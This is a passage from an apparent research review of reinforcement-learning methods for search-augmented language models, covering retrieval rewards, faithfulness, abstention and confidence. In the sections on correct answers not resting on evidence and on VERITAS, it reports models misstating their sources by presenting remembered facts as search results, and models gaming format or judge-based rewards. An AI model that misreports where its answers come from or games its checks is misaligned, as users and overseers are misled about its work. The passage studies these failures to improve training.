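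| Method | Counts reported by | TriviaQA | PopQA | Fewer on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | Tang and colleagues | 1.11 | 1.26 | 12% |
| Search-R1 | Qi and colleagues | 1.65 | 1.90 | 13% |
| HiPRAG | Tang and colleagues | 2.04 | 2.03 | 0% |
| HiPRAG | Sun and colleagues | 1.49 | 1.57 | 5% |
| Reliability supervision | Sun and colleagues | 1.20 | 1.21 | 1% |
| MetaRAG | Qi and colleagues | 1.19 | 1.85 | 36% |
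| Rejection sampling | Tang and colleagues | 0.92 | 1.46 | 37% |
| GiGPO | Qi and colleagues | 0.71 | 1.14 | 38% |
| SAAS | Tang and colleagues | 0.56 | 1.01 | 45% |

Search counts for the same method differ a good deal between papers, so the last column is safer to compare than the totals. Search-R1 adjusts how often it searches only slightly to what the model can answer without searching, and HiPRAG hardly adjusts at all. Reliability supervision lowers the number of searches on both sets without shifting searches towards PopQA. SAAS, which directly tests what the model can answer without searching, shows the largest difference.

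Rejection sampling and GiGPO also show a large difference, although neither penalizes searching. Models may therefore have some ability to search selectively before reinforcement learning, and giving the whole trajectory a single score may weaken it. Averages cannot show whether this is true, because PopQA's obscure subjects may also take more attempts to find.

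## Does paying for good retrieval help? Two studies that disagree

A model can search at the right moment and still write a query that finds nothing useful. One remedy is to reward it for retrieving text that contains the answer. Two studies from 2025 tried this with the same training questions and search engine and reached opposite conclusions. One found that the extra reward brought little or no benefit, and the other built a training method around it.

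### A bonus for failed attempts that found the answer

In their May 2025 follow-up to Search-R1, Jin and colleagues added a retrieval bonus, λᵣ, to their reward for the answer and the format. The bonus applies only when the answer is wrong, the format is correct, and the retrieved text contains the reference answer. The response then receives λᵣ in addition to the format weight (0.2 for the 3B model and 0.4 for the 7B).

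They tried bonuses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and kept 0.1, which worked best. With that bonus, the 3B model earns 0.3 instead of 0.2 when its searches find the answer but its final answer is wrong. A correct final answer earns no bonus, whatever the searches found.

The bonus gives a good search some credit even when the final answer is wrong. Suppose the 3B model, trained with GRPO, makes five attempts at a question. One is right, and two of the four failures retrieved the answer. Without the bonus, each failure has an advantage of −0.50. With it, the two that retrieved the answer get −0.33 and the other two get −0.66.

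The table shows average exact match on the seven question sets.

| Starting model | Algorithm | Without bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | PPO | 0.389 | 0.340 |
| 3B base | GRPO | 0.382 | 0.385 |
| 7B base | PPO | 0.434 | 0.419 |
| 7B base | GRPO | 0.420 | 0.410 |

The bonus clearly hurt in one run, the 3B model with PPO, which scored lower on all seven sets. The other differences are small. Part of that run's five-point drop may be chance, since there is no obvious reason why a bonus of 0.1 would lower the 3B model's score under PPO but not under GRPO.

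Jin and colleagues conclude that retrieval rewards are unnecessary. They argue that the model already learns to write good queries from the answer reward, because finding the right text makes a right answer more likely. They add that rewarding string matches may push the model away from ways of searching it would otherwise have learned.

Jin and colleagues' experiment is a weak test of whether rewarding good retrieval helps. If the model answers correctly with probability q once it has the right text, the bonus λᵣ raises the expected reward for finding that text by only λᵣ(1 − q), which is 0.05 when q is 0.5 and the bonus is 0.1. A larger bonus causes a different problem. With a bonus of 0.5, the 7B model earns 0.9 for retrieving the answer and then getting it wrong, so it gains only 0.1 more by answering correctly. Larger bonuses did lower the score in the experiment, but this would happen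 even if better retrieval were worth rewarding.

### The faults that outcome-only training leaves behind

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, started from the opposite suspicion. They trained the 3B and 7B instruct models with GRPO and an exact-match reward, then looked for three faults in the trajectories:

- The model answers without searching.
- The model sends the same query more than once.
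- The model writes a search call with broken tags or a meaningless query, such as a blank space.

At least one of these faults occurred in 23.36% of the 3B model's trajectories. Trajectories with a fault did much worse than the rest:

| | 3B, with a fault | 3B, without | 7B, with a fault | 7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval recall | 43.23% | 64.48% | 37.43% | 67.92% |
| Exact match | 19.78% | 52.04% | 17.40% | 56.90% |

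The exact-match figures need some caution. Combined with the share of faulty trajectories, they imply an overall score of about 44.5% for the 3B model, but Wang and colleagues report 36.0% for what seems to be the same model. The recall figures, however, agree with the model's reported overall recall of 59.5%.

This gap does not show that the faults caused the failures. If a question is obscure, the first search is likely to return nothing useful, and the model may then repeat its query because it cannot generate a better one. Zhao and colleagues found that the 2018 Wikipedia copy lacked some of the necessary evidence for over a third of their multi-hop training questions, so sometimes no query could have worked. Part of the recall gap also follows from the definition of recall, because a trajectory without a search has a recall of zero.

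Some of the faults must do harm, because a broken search call uses up one of four turns and returns nothing, and a repeated query brings back the same passages. Comparing attempts at the same question with and without faults would show how much harm they do, but Wang and colleagues compared the two groups across all questions.

By their figures, removing every fault would raise the 3B model's recall by at most about five points (23.36% of the 21-point gap), even if the faults explained the whole gap. Among trajectories that failed to retrieve the answer, 33.3% of the 3B model's and 19.58% of the 7B model's had a fault. Most retrieval failures therefore came from searches that were properly written and not repeated, but still missed the answer.

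### Training retrieval first and answers second

Wang and colleagues propose DeSA, short for decoupling search and answering. In the first stage, an attempt earns 1 if the reference answer appears anywhere in the text it retrieved and 0 otherwise, regardless of what the model answers. The second stage starts from the resulting model and rewards only answers that exactly match the reference. R1-Searcher also trained searching before answering, but its first stage rewarded any search, useful or not.

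The first stage has to be short. Exact match rose for about 50 steps and then dropped abruptly, while recall kept rising. The model can lose its ability to answer without lowering its recall reward. When the second stage began from step 100 or 200 instead of step 50, the model took much longer to recover and training was less stable. Deciding when to switch therefore requires tracking exact match, even though the first stage does not train on it.

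The table follows the 3B model through the two stages.

| | Outcome-only training | DeSA after stage one | DeSA after stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories with a fault | 23.36% | 14.60% | 6.96% |
| Retrieval recall | 59.50% | 62.55% | 64.50% |
| Exact match | 36.00% | 29.2% | 40.33% |

About half of the drop in faults came in the second stage, when retrieval was not rewarded. Recall also rose by another two points in that stage. This partly supports Jin and colleagues, since the answer reward improved searching once the model had a better starting point.

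The drop in faulty trajectories also explains only part of the gain in recall. If nothing else had changed, recall would have reached about 63.0%. The remaining point and a half must come from better queries or more of them.

Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the faults directly, by subtracting 0.2 in the first stage from the reward for any attempt that contained one. The faults fell further, to 5.09% after stage one. But after about 40 steps, recall in training lagged behind the version without the penalty, and the final score was 0.347, compared with DeSA's 0.363. The faults therefore seem to be more a result of poor searching than its main cause. The penalty may also have discouraged the model from searching, since it can avoid repeating a query by searching only once.

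### How large the gains are

Averaged over the seven question sets, DeSA raised exact match from 0.336 to 0.363 for the 3B instruct model (a relative gain of 8.0%) and from 0.396 to 0.418 for the 7B (5.6%). More than half of the 3B gain comes from Bamboogle, where the score rose from 0.232 to 0.347, or about 14 more correct answers out of 125. Without Bamboogle, the average 3B gain is 1.3 points instead of 2.7, and the 3B model got slightly worse on NQ. The 7B gains are more even, with nearly four points each on NQ, HotpotQA and MuSiQue and a small loss on Bamboogle.

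The baseline scores match the published results of Search-R1 with GRPO, a setup that tended to collapse in long runs. Stabilizing the training helped far more than DeSA did. Deng and colleagues trained the same two starting models with GRPO and a likelihood penalty, and reached 0.441 and 0.483 without a retrieval reward. The base models that Jin and colleagues trained with GRPO and a format reward also beat DeSA at both sizes, scoring 0.382 and 0.420. DeSA thus shows that a retrieval reward can improve a weak run, but not that a strong run needs one.

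### Looking for the difference between the two studies

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that none of the early studies of search systems varied only the form of the reward. The same problem makes these two studies hard to compare, because they differ in the starting model, the number of stages, the algorithm and the bonus itself.

Two-stage training cannot be the whole explanation. Wang and colleagues also trained the 3B model in a single stage, with half the reward for recall and half for exact match. It scored 0.350, compared with 0.363 for DeSA and 0.336 for outcome-only training. So adding a retrieval reward in a single stage appeared to help in this study but not in the other. Wang and colleagues attribute the 1.3-point gap between single-stage and two-stage training to conflicting pressures from the two rewards, but the gap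 is too small to be conclusive.

The starting model does not explain the difference either. Jin and colleagues used base models and Wang and colleagues used instruct models, but *Search and Refine During Think* (2025) reports a clear benefit for a base model. Its system, AutoRefine, has the model write notes on what it has retrieved, and the retrieval reward raised average exact match from 0.376 to 0.405. The gain was 4.4 points on NQ and 3.7 on HotpotQA. There was no gain on Bamboogle, the smallest test set, so the improvement in the average does not come from there. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* defines this reward as a check for the reference answer in the model's notes. This is stricter than checking the raw passages in that the model has to pick the answer out, but the model could also earn the reward by writing down an answer it remembered.

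The choice of algorithm seems to matter less than one might expect. The bonus did most harm under PPO, but it did not help much under GRPO either. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a benefit from rewarding each turn, using PPO, a 7B base model and Search-R1's code. The language model GPT-OSS-120B judged each turn, and the model being trained received the reward at the end of that turn. Exact match averaged 0.447, compared with 0.432 for the answer reward alone. The paper also lists an average of 0.429 for a version that merges all the rewards into one final score, but that row repeats the retrieval-bonus results of Jin and colleagues, and its seven scores actually average 0.419. The gain from rewarding each turn could come from the better judge as well as from the timing. Some of it may also come from fewer format errors, since the share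 of correctly formatted attempts rose from 89.5% to 99.9%.

The bonus itself differs more than its name suggests. The table compares what three rewards pay for an attempt in the correct format.

| Attempt | Jin and colleagues, 3B | Wang and colleagues, single stage | DeSA, stage one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, answer retrieved | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, answer not retrieved | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong, answer retrieved | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
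| Wrong, answer not retrieved | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Jin and colleagues reward a lucky guess as much as a right answer backed by evidence. Wang and colleagues' single-stage reward gives the guess half as much, so the model has a much stronger reason to find the supporting text. But it also discourages the model from answering from memory, even when it knows the answer.

Giving a bonus even when the answer is wrong carries its own risk. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which trained a medical search agent, describes a format bonus that the model earned whether or not its answer was right. The format score rose steadily, while the share of right answers fluctuated without improving. When the model could earn the bonus only with a right answer, both scores rose. But a retrieval bonus with this restriction could no longer help on failed attempts, which is its purpose. *SIGHT* (2026) still gives an attempt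 a reward of 0.2 when the answer appears in the model's evidence notes, even if its final answer is wrong.

### Giving the credit to the search itself

Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) offer the best evidence on these explanations in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*. In every run, they trained the instruct model Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the same 14,000 questions, changing only what counted as good retrieval and which tokens received the credit. Each attempt had at most four turns, and the program ran only the first query in each search call, so no version could gain by sending more queries at once.

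They built the questions from linked facts in Wikipedia and recorded which passages support each fact. This allowed them to compare three measures of retrieval:

- **Answer match** is 1 once the reference answer appears in a retrieved document, much like the checks in the two earlier studies.
- **Coverage** is the share of the needed facts whose supporting passages the model has retrieved.
- **Coverage with dependencies** counts a fact only after the model has also retrieved the facts it depends on.

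One question is which dynasty the father of Burma's monarch of 1171–1174 belonged to. The model's first search returned a passage that identifies the monarch as Naratheinkha and another that describes Narathu as a king of the Pagan dynasty. It did not return the passage showing that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father. Coverage is therefore 2/3, and coverage with dependencies is 1/3. Answer match would already be complete, because the retrieved text contains the dynasty's name.

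This looseness is common. In a sample of 3,840 training attempts, the retrieved text contained the answer about 54% of the time, while coverage with dependencies averaged only 21%. Coverage, however, can be too strict, because a passage outside the annotations may also support the answer.

For each measure, a search earns credit only for progress beyond the best point reached so far, so repeating a successful query earns nothing. If φ(t) is the measure after search t, the credit is

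$$e_t = \max\Big(0,\; \phi(t) - \max_{u<t}\phi(u)\Big)$$

Huang and colleagues used this credit in two ways. The first adds a quarter of an attempt's total credit to its reward, which GRPO turns into a single advantage shared by every token. The second standardizes each search's credit against the credits at the same search step in all attempts at the same question, then adds half the result to the advantage of that query's tokens, leaving the answer reward unchanged.

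Suppose one of five attempts is right, and the first search succeeded in that attempt and in one of the failures. With the answer reward alone, every token in a failed attempt has an advantage of −0.45. If the trainer adds the bonus to the whole attempt, the advantage in the failure with the good search rises to −0.09, which reduces the penalty for the query and the wrong answer equally. If the trainer credits only the search, the good query gets about +0.10, before an adjustment for the length of the call, and the wrong answer stays at −0.45. The model can then learn to repeat the query and avoid the mistake.

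The scores below are average F1 in percent over 3,197 questions from the usual seven sets. Training with the answer reward alone gave 51.25.

| Measure of retrieval | Credit to the whole attempt | Credit to the search | Credit to the search, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 | 50.39 |
| Coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 | 52.22 |
| Coverage with dependencies | 52.82 | 52.96 | – |

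In the shuffled versions, the trainer randomly reassigned the credits earned at a given search step among attempts at the same question. For answer match, this left the model slightly worse than with no retrieval reward. The benefit evidently depends on giving the credit to the query that earned it.

All six unshuffled versions beat the answer reward alone, including the one that added answer match to the whole attempt. A crude string match in a single stage can therefore help, at least with this model and GRPO. Better annotations helped only when the trainer gave the credit to the search, and the three measures gave almost the same result when it added the credit to the whole attempt.

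The evidence for crediting the search is weaker than the F1 scores suggest. By exact match, coverage credited to the search is still best, at 42.63 compared with 39.22 for the answer reward alone. But crediting the search rather than the whole attempt improves answer match by only half a point and makes coverage with dependencies slightly worse. Chance can move an exact-match score on this many questions by about a point. Huang and colleagues also used these test sets to guide their design decisions, and they tested only one model size and one search engine.

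Given their results, the form of the bonus is the most plausible remaining reason for the disagreement. Jin and colleagues gave a small bonus only to failed attempts and spread it over the whole attempt, including the mistake that followed the search. Wei and colleagues also found that spreading the credit lowers accuracy. In a two-turn test on TriviaQA with GRPO, exact match was 0.501 when each turn received its own reward and 0.335 when the trainer merged the rewards into one score. But neither Jin and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues compared a bonus for failures only with a bonus for every attempt, so the effect of that choice is an inference. Noise probably explains part of the disagreement too, since most of the effects in both 2025 studies are under three points.

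### Whether the answer reward already teaches good queries

Huang and colleagues found that a retrieval reward helped mostly in groups where the answer scores differed. With coverage, crediting searches only in those groups gave an F1 of 54.02, almost the full benefit, while crediting them only in groups where all the answers had the same score gave 52.07. When every attempt at a question fails, the answer reward gives no training signal, and a separate sample of training attempts suggests that a retrieval reward rarely gives one either. The sample contained 183 groups in which every answer scored zero, and the retrieval measures differed between attempts in only 35 of them. In the rest, all the attempts had made equal progress, so they would have earned the same retrieval reward too.

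Rewarding only the answer also leaves room for better searching when some attempts succeed. On 1,200 questions that Huang and colleagues had set aside, the model trained on answers alone retrieved 27.51% of the needed evidence on average. The model trained with coverage credit retrieved 31.97% with only slightly more searches (2.55 per question, compared with 2.45). When the two models had found the same share of the evidence, neither was consistently better at answering, so the credit had improved the model's searching but not its use of the evidence.

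Zhao and colleagues test more directly whether the answer reward teaches good queries. They ran Qwen3-8B, trained with Search-R1's method, on 2,000 new questions. At each search, they also gave the untrained model the same history and had it write its own next query. The trained model's queries found 37.23% of the supporting documents, compared with 41.73% for the untrained model's. The trained model did retrieve fewer documents it had already seen, 4.20% compared with 7.87%. Training on answers had apparently taught it to look in new places, but its individual queries had become slightly worse. This counts against Jin and colleagues' explanation, even if the bonus they tested didn't help.

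Better queries did not guarantee better answers, though. In the same comparison, GiGPO, which gives separate credit to individual steps, raised the share of supporting documents found per query from 40.00% to 49.58%, but its exact match was 63.50%, compared with 63.98% for Search-R1's method. The answer reward alone had the highest average in three of five combinations of model and search-call format. The model trained with GiGPO also searched less, 1.67 times per question compared with 2.00 for Search-R1's method. Zhao and colleagues suggest that GiGPO encourages short attempts because it discounts rewards for steps far from the end. A third method, IGPO, rewards each search that makes the right answer more probable. Its model searched more, 3.00 times per question, but 40.15% of what it retrieved repeated earlier results.

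## When a correct answer does not rest on the evidence found

A model can give the right answer even when its searches have failed. If only the final answer is rewarded, the model receives the same reward whether it found the answer in a document, recalled it from memory or guessed it.

*SOAR* gives an example from Search-R1. The question is where France and the United States signed the Louisiana Purchase in 1803. The model searched for the question almost word for word and got three documents, which covered the price, the date of the treaty and the later ceremonies, but not the place of signing. The model then wrote that it knew from the search results that the place was Paris, and answered "Paris". The answer is right, so the reward is 1, and training can reinforce everything the model wrote, including the false statement that the search results gave the place.

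### Three tests of the steps in a trajectory

Zhichao Xu, Zongyu Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, measured how often the steps of a trajectory follow from each other, which they call faithfulness. They used three tests:

- Does the search query follow from the reasoning just before it?
- Does the reasoning after a search use the text that came back?
- Does the final answer follow from the last block of reasoning?

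Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an older model trained to decide whether one text implies another both judged the queries. On NQ, they agreed on 94.7% of the queries from Search-R1's 7B model, but kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.058. Xu, Wu and colleagues say low values like this arise because nearly every query passes. However, kappa calculated from their published pass rates and agreement would be about 0.5, so one of the figures may be wrong.

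Claude also judged the use of retrieved text. The researchers had trained a smaller judge, and Claude agreed with it on 88.0% of Search-R1's cases on NQ. One of the researchers labelled 100 examples by hand and agreed with the smaller judge on 91 of them.

A program checked whether the final answer appeared word for word in the last block of reasoning. The researchers also used the implication model to check whether the answer followed from that reasoning, but the two checks agreed on only 75.6% of the NQ cases. The researchers read some of the disagreements and found that the implication model often rejected short answers that did follow from the reasoning, so they relied on the word-for-word check.

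Both main measures are easier to pass than the questions suggest. Claude is asked only whether the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information, so reasoning that discusses a passage but misreads it could pass. The word check accepts any reasoning that contains the answer, even if nothing supports it. The Louisiana Purchase trajectory would pass this check because "Paris" appears in the reasoning. The check can also be too strict, because it fails an answer that the reasoning supports in different words.

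### Accurate models with poor scores

The table gives the results for 7B models. Each cell shows the score on NQ, then on HotpotQA.

| Model | Exact match | Query follows from reasoning | Reasoning uses the evidence | Answer appears in last reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.480 / 0.433 | 0.935 / 0.817 | 0.685 / 0.564 | 0.808 / 0.774 |
| Search-R1 with format reward | 0.488 / 0.436 | 0.906 / 0.827 | 0.241 / 0.236 | 0.032 / 0.122 |
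| ReSearch (base) | 0.396 / 0.406 | 0.869 / 0.808 | 0.707 / 0.586 | 0.877 / 0.912 |
| DeSA | 0.468 / 0.424 | 0.627 / 0.256 | 0.255 / 0.160 | 0.575 / 0.485 |

Search-R1 did not use the retrieved text in its reasoning in almost a third of cases on NQ and more than two fifths on HotpotQA. A model's accuracy does not reliably indicate how well it uses the evidence. ReSearch has the lowest exact match of the models compared on both datasets, but the highest scores for using the evidence. Xu, Wu and colleagues conclude that every model they tested writes queries that follow from its reasoning, but DeSA's score of 0.256 on this measure on HotpotQA contradicts that conclusion.

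The version of Search-R1 trained with a format reward is slightly more accurate than the original, but its answer appears in the last block of reasoning in only 3.2% of cases on NQ. The researchers read some of its trajectories to find out why. After a search, the model often wrote only that it needed to find something out, then searched again without discussing the documents. It tended to continue until it ran out of searches and had to answer. It might therefore write that it needs to find the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, then immediately answer with a name.

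The format reward plausibly causes this. The checker requires a block of reasoning after each set of results, regardless of what the block contains, so a sentence that restates the question meets the requirement.

Xu, Wu and colleagues do not explain DeSA's low scores. DeSA's first training stage rewards the model for finding the answer and its second for giving it, so neither rewards the model for discussing what it finds.

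### Whether terse reasoning matters

A model may use a retrieved passage without writing about it, and there is some evidence that models trained this way do. With a format reward, Search-R1 scored 0.488 on NQ, while the same base model trained without a search engine scored 0.297. The retrieved text must have helped with many answers, even though the reasoning rarely mentions it.

*EchoSpec* offers more direct evidence by repeating false claims in the document collection. With eight copies of a false claim, Search-R1 switched to the false answer on 66% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so its answers clearly depend on what it retrieves. A low score for using the evidence therefore often means that the model used the text without writing down how, not that it ignored the text.

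A model's answer is less likely to be right when the model makes up its evidence. *SOAR* used the language model GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether the reasoning or the answer depended on facts in the retrieved text, and counted it as evidence fabrication if neither did. Search-R1's 3B model fabricated evidence in 16.08% of trajectories, with rates of 7.57% among those with a right answer and 24.14% among those with a wrong one. These rates imply that its answers were right about 23% of the time when it fabricated evidence and 54% of the time otherwise. Some of this gap must come from hard questions, which make both fabrication and mistakes more likely, but an answer with fabricated evidence is still much less likely to be right, and a reader can't tell this from the reasoning.

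The model reached "Paris" by filling a gap in the evidence with something it seemed to remember, a habit that can easily produce a wrong answer. In another example, Search-R1 was asked which film came out first, *Ek Ladka Ek Ladki* or *The Original Latin Kings of Comedy*. It found information about only one of them, supplied a release date of 1978 for the other from memory, and chose the wrong film. The actual dates were 1992 and 2002.

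Terse reasoning also makes an answer harder to check. A reader can go straight to the passage that contains the answer if the reasoning identifies it, but may have to read everything the model retrieved if the reasoning only restates the question. With four searches, three passages per search and about 100 words per passage, that is about 1,200 words for an answer of one or two words. False reasoning is worse, because a reader who trusts it will not check at all, and one who does check has to read every passage to confirm that none mentions Paris.

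### VERITAS: a small reward for using the evidence

Xu, Wu and colleagues propose VERITAS, a training method that adds two of their tests to Search-R1's reward:

$$R = R_{\text{EM}} + 0.05\,R_{\text{evidence}} + 0.02\,R_{\text{answer}}$$

The first term of the reward is exact match, the second scores whether the reasoning uses the retrieved text, and the third scores whether the answer appears in the last reasoning step. The reward omits the test of queries because Search-R1 already did well on it. The weights on the second and third terms are small enough that a wrong answer with perfect reasoning earns only 0.07. Performance fell with weights above 0.05.

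Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have been too slow and expensive to judge every trajectory during training, so the researchers had it label 27,000 samples from Search-R1 and trained a 14B Qwen model on 24,000 of them to reproduce the labels. During the first pass through the training questions, the search model earned only the answer reward. The weights on the other two rewards then rose gradually over half a pass.

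The table shows averages over the seven question sets for 7B base models trained with PPO.

| Training | Exact match | Reasoning uses the evidence | Answer appears in last reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0.431 | 0.608 | 0.808 |
| Search-R1 with format reward | 0.436 | 0.363 | 0.150 |
| VERITAS, evidence reward only | 0.447 | 0.697 | 0.869 |
| VERITAS, answer-in-reasoning reward only | 0.439 | 0.652 | 0.865 |
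| VERITAS, both | 0.445 | 0.693 | 0.870 |

VERITAS did better than Search-R1 on all three measures. The gain in accuracy is small but seems stable, since three runs with the evidence reward scored 0.442, 0.446 and 0.445. The nine-point gain in the use of evidence is less certain, because the 14B judge that gave the reward during training also scored the trained models. Part of that gain may come from learning what the judge accepts.

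Results on individual datasets only weakly support the conclusion by Xu, Wu and colleagues that more faithful reasoning leads to more accurate answers. If better use of the evidence were producing the gains in accuracy, the two should rise together. With the evidence reward, exact match rose most on 2WikiMultiHopQA, by 4.2 points, but the use of evidence there rose by only half a point. On NQ, the use of evidence rose by 17 points and exact match by 0.4.

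When the evidence reward applied from the first step, the score for using evidence reached 0.766, but exact match was only 0.433. The researchers describe this as the model exploiting the reward, but the model was still as accurate as Search-R1. Its evidence score on 2WikiMultiHopQA was 0.595, compared with 0.354 for the version with the delayed reward. Someone who must check the answers might prefer this model if an independent judge confirmed the improvement.

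### SOAR: labelling what comes from memory

VERITAS lets the model use its memory, and there is often no reason to forbid this. The problem in the Louisiana Purchase example is that the model presented a remembered fact as a search result. *SOAR*, from October 2026, tries to separate remembered facts from search results.

Each time the model searches, the program sends the query to the search engine. It also sends the query to the model in a new conversation, where the model lists facts it knows about the subject. The new conversation leaves out the model's earlier reasoning because that might influence what it claims to remember. The program then returns the model's list, labelled "internal", and the search results, labelled "external", to the original conversation. The model must state which of the two it is relying on before it gives its final answer.

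The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{match}}$$

where each term is 1 or 0 before the trainer normalises the total. The last term is 1 if the answer appears in the source that the model named. If the model answers "Paris", names the external source and no retrieved document mentions Paris, it loses 0.1. If it names the internal source and had listed Paris there, it gets the full 1.3. The reward therefore encourages the model to be accurate about where an answer came from, without discouraging it from using what it knows. It does not check whether the remembered facts are true.

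With the 3B base model, average exact match was 0.414, compared with 0.372 for Search-R1 trained with a format reward. With the 7B base model, the scores were 0.448 and 0.415. The results for fabrication are more striking:

| 3B model | Right answers | Wrong answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 7.57% | 24.14% | 16.08% |
| Two labelled sources, no match reward | 2.75% | 10.79% | 6.75% |
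| SOAR | 1.34% | 6.92% | 4.05% |

This comparison may be flawed. The judge's instructions define fabrication as reasoning or an answer that does not depend on facts in the information block. For Search-R1, that block contains only search results, but for SOAR it also contains facts the model remembered. If the judge saw the whole block, an answer from memory would count as fabricated for Search-R1 and as grounded for SOAR. Over three quarters of the reduction came from introducing the two sources, before any reward for matching them, as one would expect if this difference mattered. People who checked 200 of the judge's decisions agreed with 197, but they applied the same definition.

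The match reward's own effect, a reduction from 6.75% to 4.05%, is better evidence because both models had the same two sources. Even if the definition accounts for some of the larger reduction, showing the remembered facts is useful because a reader can see that "Paris" came from memory and decide whether to look it up.

### Why the answer reward discourages "I don't know"

Sometimes neither the documents nor the model's memory contains the answer, and the best response is to say so. But exact-match scoring gives this response zero, the same as a wrong guess.

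Suppose five attempts at a question find no evidence. Two abstain and three guess, one of them correctly. Under GRPO, the lucky guess has an advantage of +2.0 and each of the other four attempts has −0.5. The advantages of the three guesses add up to +1.0 and those of the two abstentions to −1.0, so the update makes guessing more likely. An abstention can never have a positive advantage, because it earns the lowest possible reward.

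*EchoSpec* measured how often a model abstained when the passages containing the answer were removed and the prompt allowed it to abstain. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 47% of these questions. After 100 steps of training with Search-R1's method, it abstained on only 3–14%, depending on the run.

How often a model abstains also depends on the prompt. The released Search-R1 model almost never abstained with its own prompt, which does not mention the option. With a prompt that did, it abstained on 36.6% of the questions with missing evidence, but also on 30.2% when the evidence was still in the collection. Some abstentions in the second group may be sensible, since the model often fails to find evidence that exists. Still, all the models tested before the researchers applied their own training method abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing.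 The models were therefore not very good at distinguishing when to abstain, even before training made them abstain less.

Search and reinforcement learning can each, without the other, make a model more likely to answer questions it should decline. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding search improved accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0% but lowered the accuracy of abstention on unanswerable ones by 12.8%. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) found that ordinary reinforcement finetuning could reduce refusals on unanswerable mathematics problems by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the ability to refuse.

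The evidence on refusals of harmful requests is mixed. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found that a 7B search agent gave harmful answers more often after PPO training for accuracy but less often after GRPO. Adding a safety reward removed most of these harmful answers in both cases.

### Making abstention worth something

The obvious remedy is to make a wrong answer cost more than an abstention. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ and an abstention earns 0, a model with probability p of being right has an expected reward of

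$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

for answering. This is better than abstaining when p is greater than λ/(1 + λ). With λ at 1, the model should answer only if it has more than an even chance of being right. With λ at 0.1, the threshold is about 9%, and with exact match, where λ is 0, it is zero.

GRPO interferes with this choice because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If two of six attempts abstain and the other four give wrong answers, each abstention has an advantage of +1.41 and each wrong answer −0.71, whether λ is 0.1 or 1. On such questions, a small penalty therefore pushes the model towards abstaining as strongly as a large one. In *EchoSpec*, GRPO with λ at 0.1 raised abstention on answerable questions to 61–79% within 50 steps. Removing the division made the size of the penalty matter again.

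Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) report a similar failure in *To Answer or to Abstain*, where they rewarded abstention instead of penalizing wrong answers. With a reward of only 0.05 for abstaining, a 7B model trained from scratch abstained on 99.9% of questions. Early in training, most groups probably contained no right answers, so only abstentions would have received positive advantages.

A model that had first imitated good searches did not collapse in this way. But mixing unanswerable questions into its training, as Shi and colleagues did for mathematics, barely taught it to abstain. With 30% unanswerable questions, it abstained only 1.8% of the time. A model trained from scratch with the same share abstained 52.2% of the time but lost a third of its accuracy.

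Zhang and colleagues' own method, AWA-RL, pays more for abstaining on questions that the model is likely to get wrong. They first estimate p for each training question using a model trained without abstention. The reward for abstaining is then

$$1 - \max(p,\, 0.05)^{\gamma} - P$$

where γ sets how strongly the method encourages answering. With γ at 0.2, and ignoring P, abstaining earns 0.45 if p is 0.05, 0.21 if p is 0.3 and 0.02 if p is 0.9. The model does better by answering when p is above about 0.25. The adjustment P lowers the reward when the model abstains more often than expected across a batch of questions, and raises it when the model abstains too little.

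The table shows results for the model that had first imitated good searches, per 1,000 questions and averaged over three multi-hop sets.

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 552 | 436 | 12 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 488 | 273 | 239 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 529 | 279 | 192 |

AWA-RL gave 157 fewer wrong answers and 23 fewer right ones. The fixed reward prevented about as many wrong answers but lost 64 right ones, so adjusting the reward to the question seems worthwhile. However, when *EchoSpec* tested the released AWA-RL model on questions with missing evidence, it never abstained. Its learned tendency to abstain may depend on the prompt or the kind of question.

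*EchoSpec*'s own training method also bases the reward for a right answer on its evidence, giving 1 if the model has retrieved the supporting passage and 0.25 otherwise. A wrong answer loses 0.1. Abstaining earns 1 if the evidence is missing and 0 if it is not. The resulting 7B model abstained on 37.6% of questions with missing evidence and 27.8% of those with the evidence intact, so it still had trouble telling the two apart. Llama-3.1-8B, trained the same way, did better, at 52.5% and 25.0%. When the 7B model answered a question from the usual seven sets, it was right 47.1% of the time, compared with 37.2% for a model trained on the same questions with an exact-match reward. In a single run, giving the full reward for right answers without evidence made little difference to the 7B model's accuracy. Removing the penalty for wrong answers lowered it to 42.3%.

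### Confidence in wrong answers

A model that does answer could at least give the user a confidence level with its answer. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct give a confidence level for each answer in three settings. They averaged these levels over the questions the model got wrong in all three, so that question difficulty was the same across settings.

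| | NQ | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.879 | 0.859 |
| Prompted to search | 0.901 | 0.911 |
| Trained with Search-R1's method | 0.948 | 0.967 |

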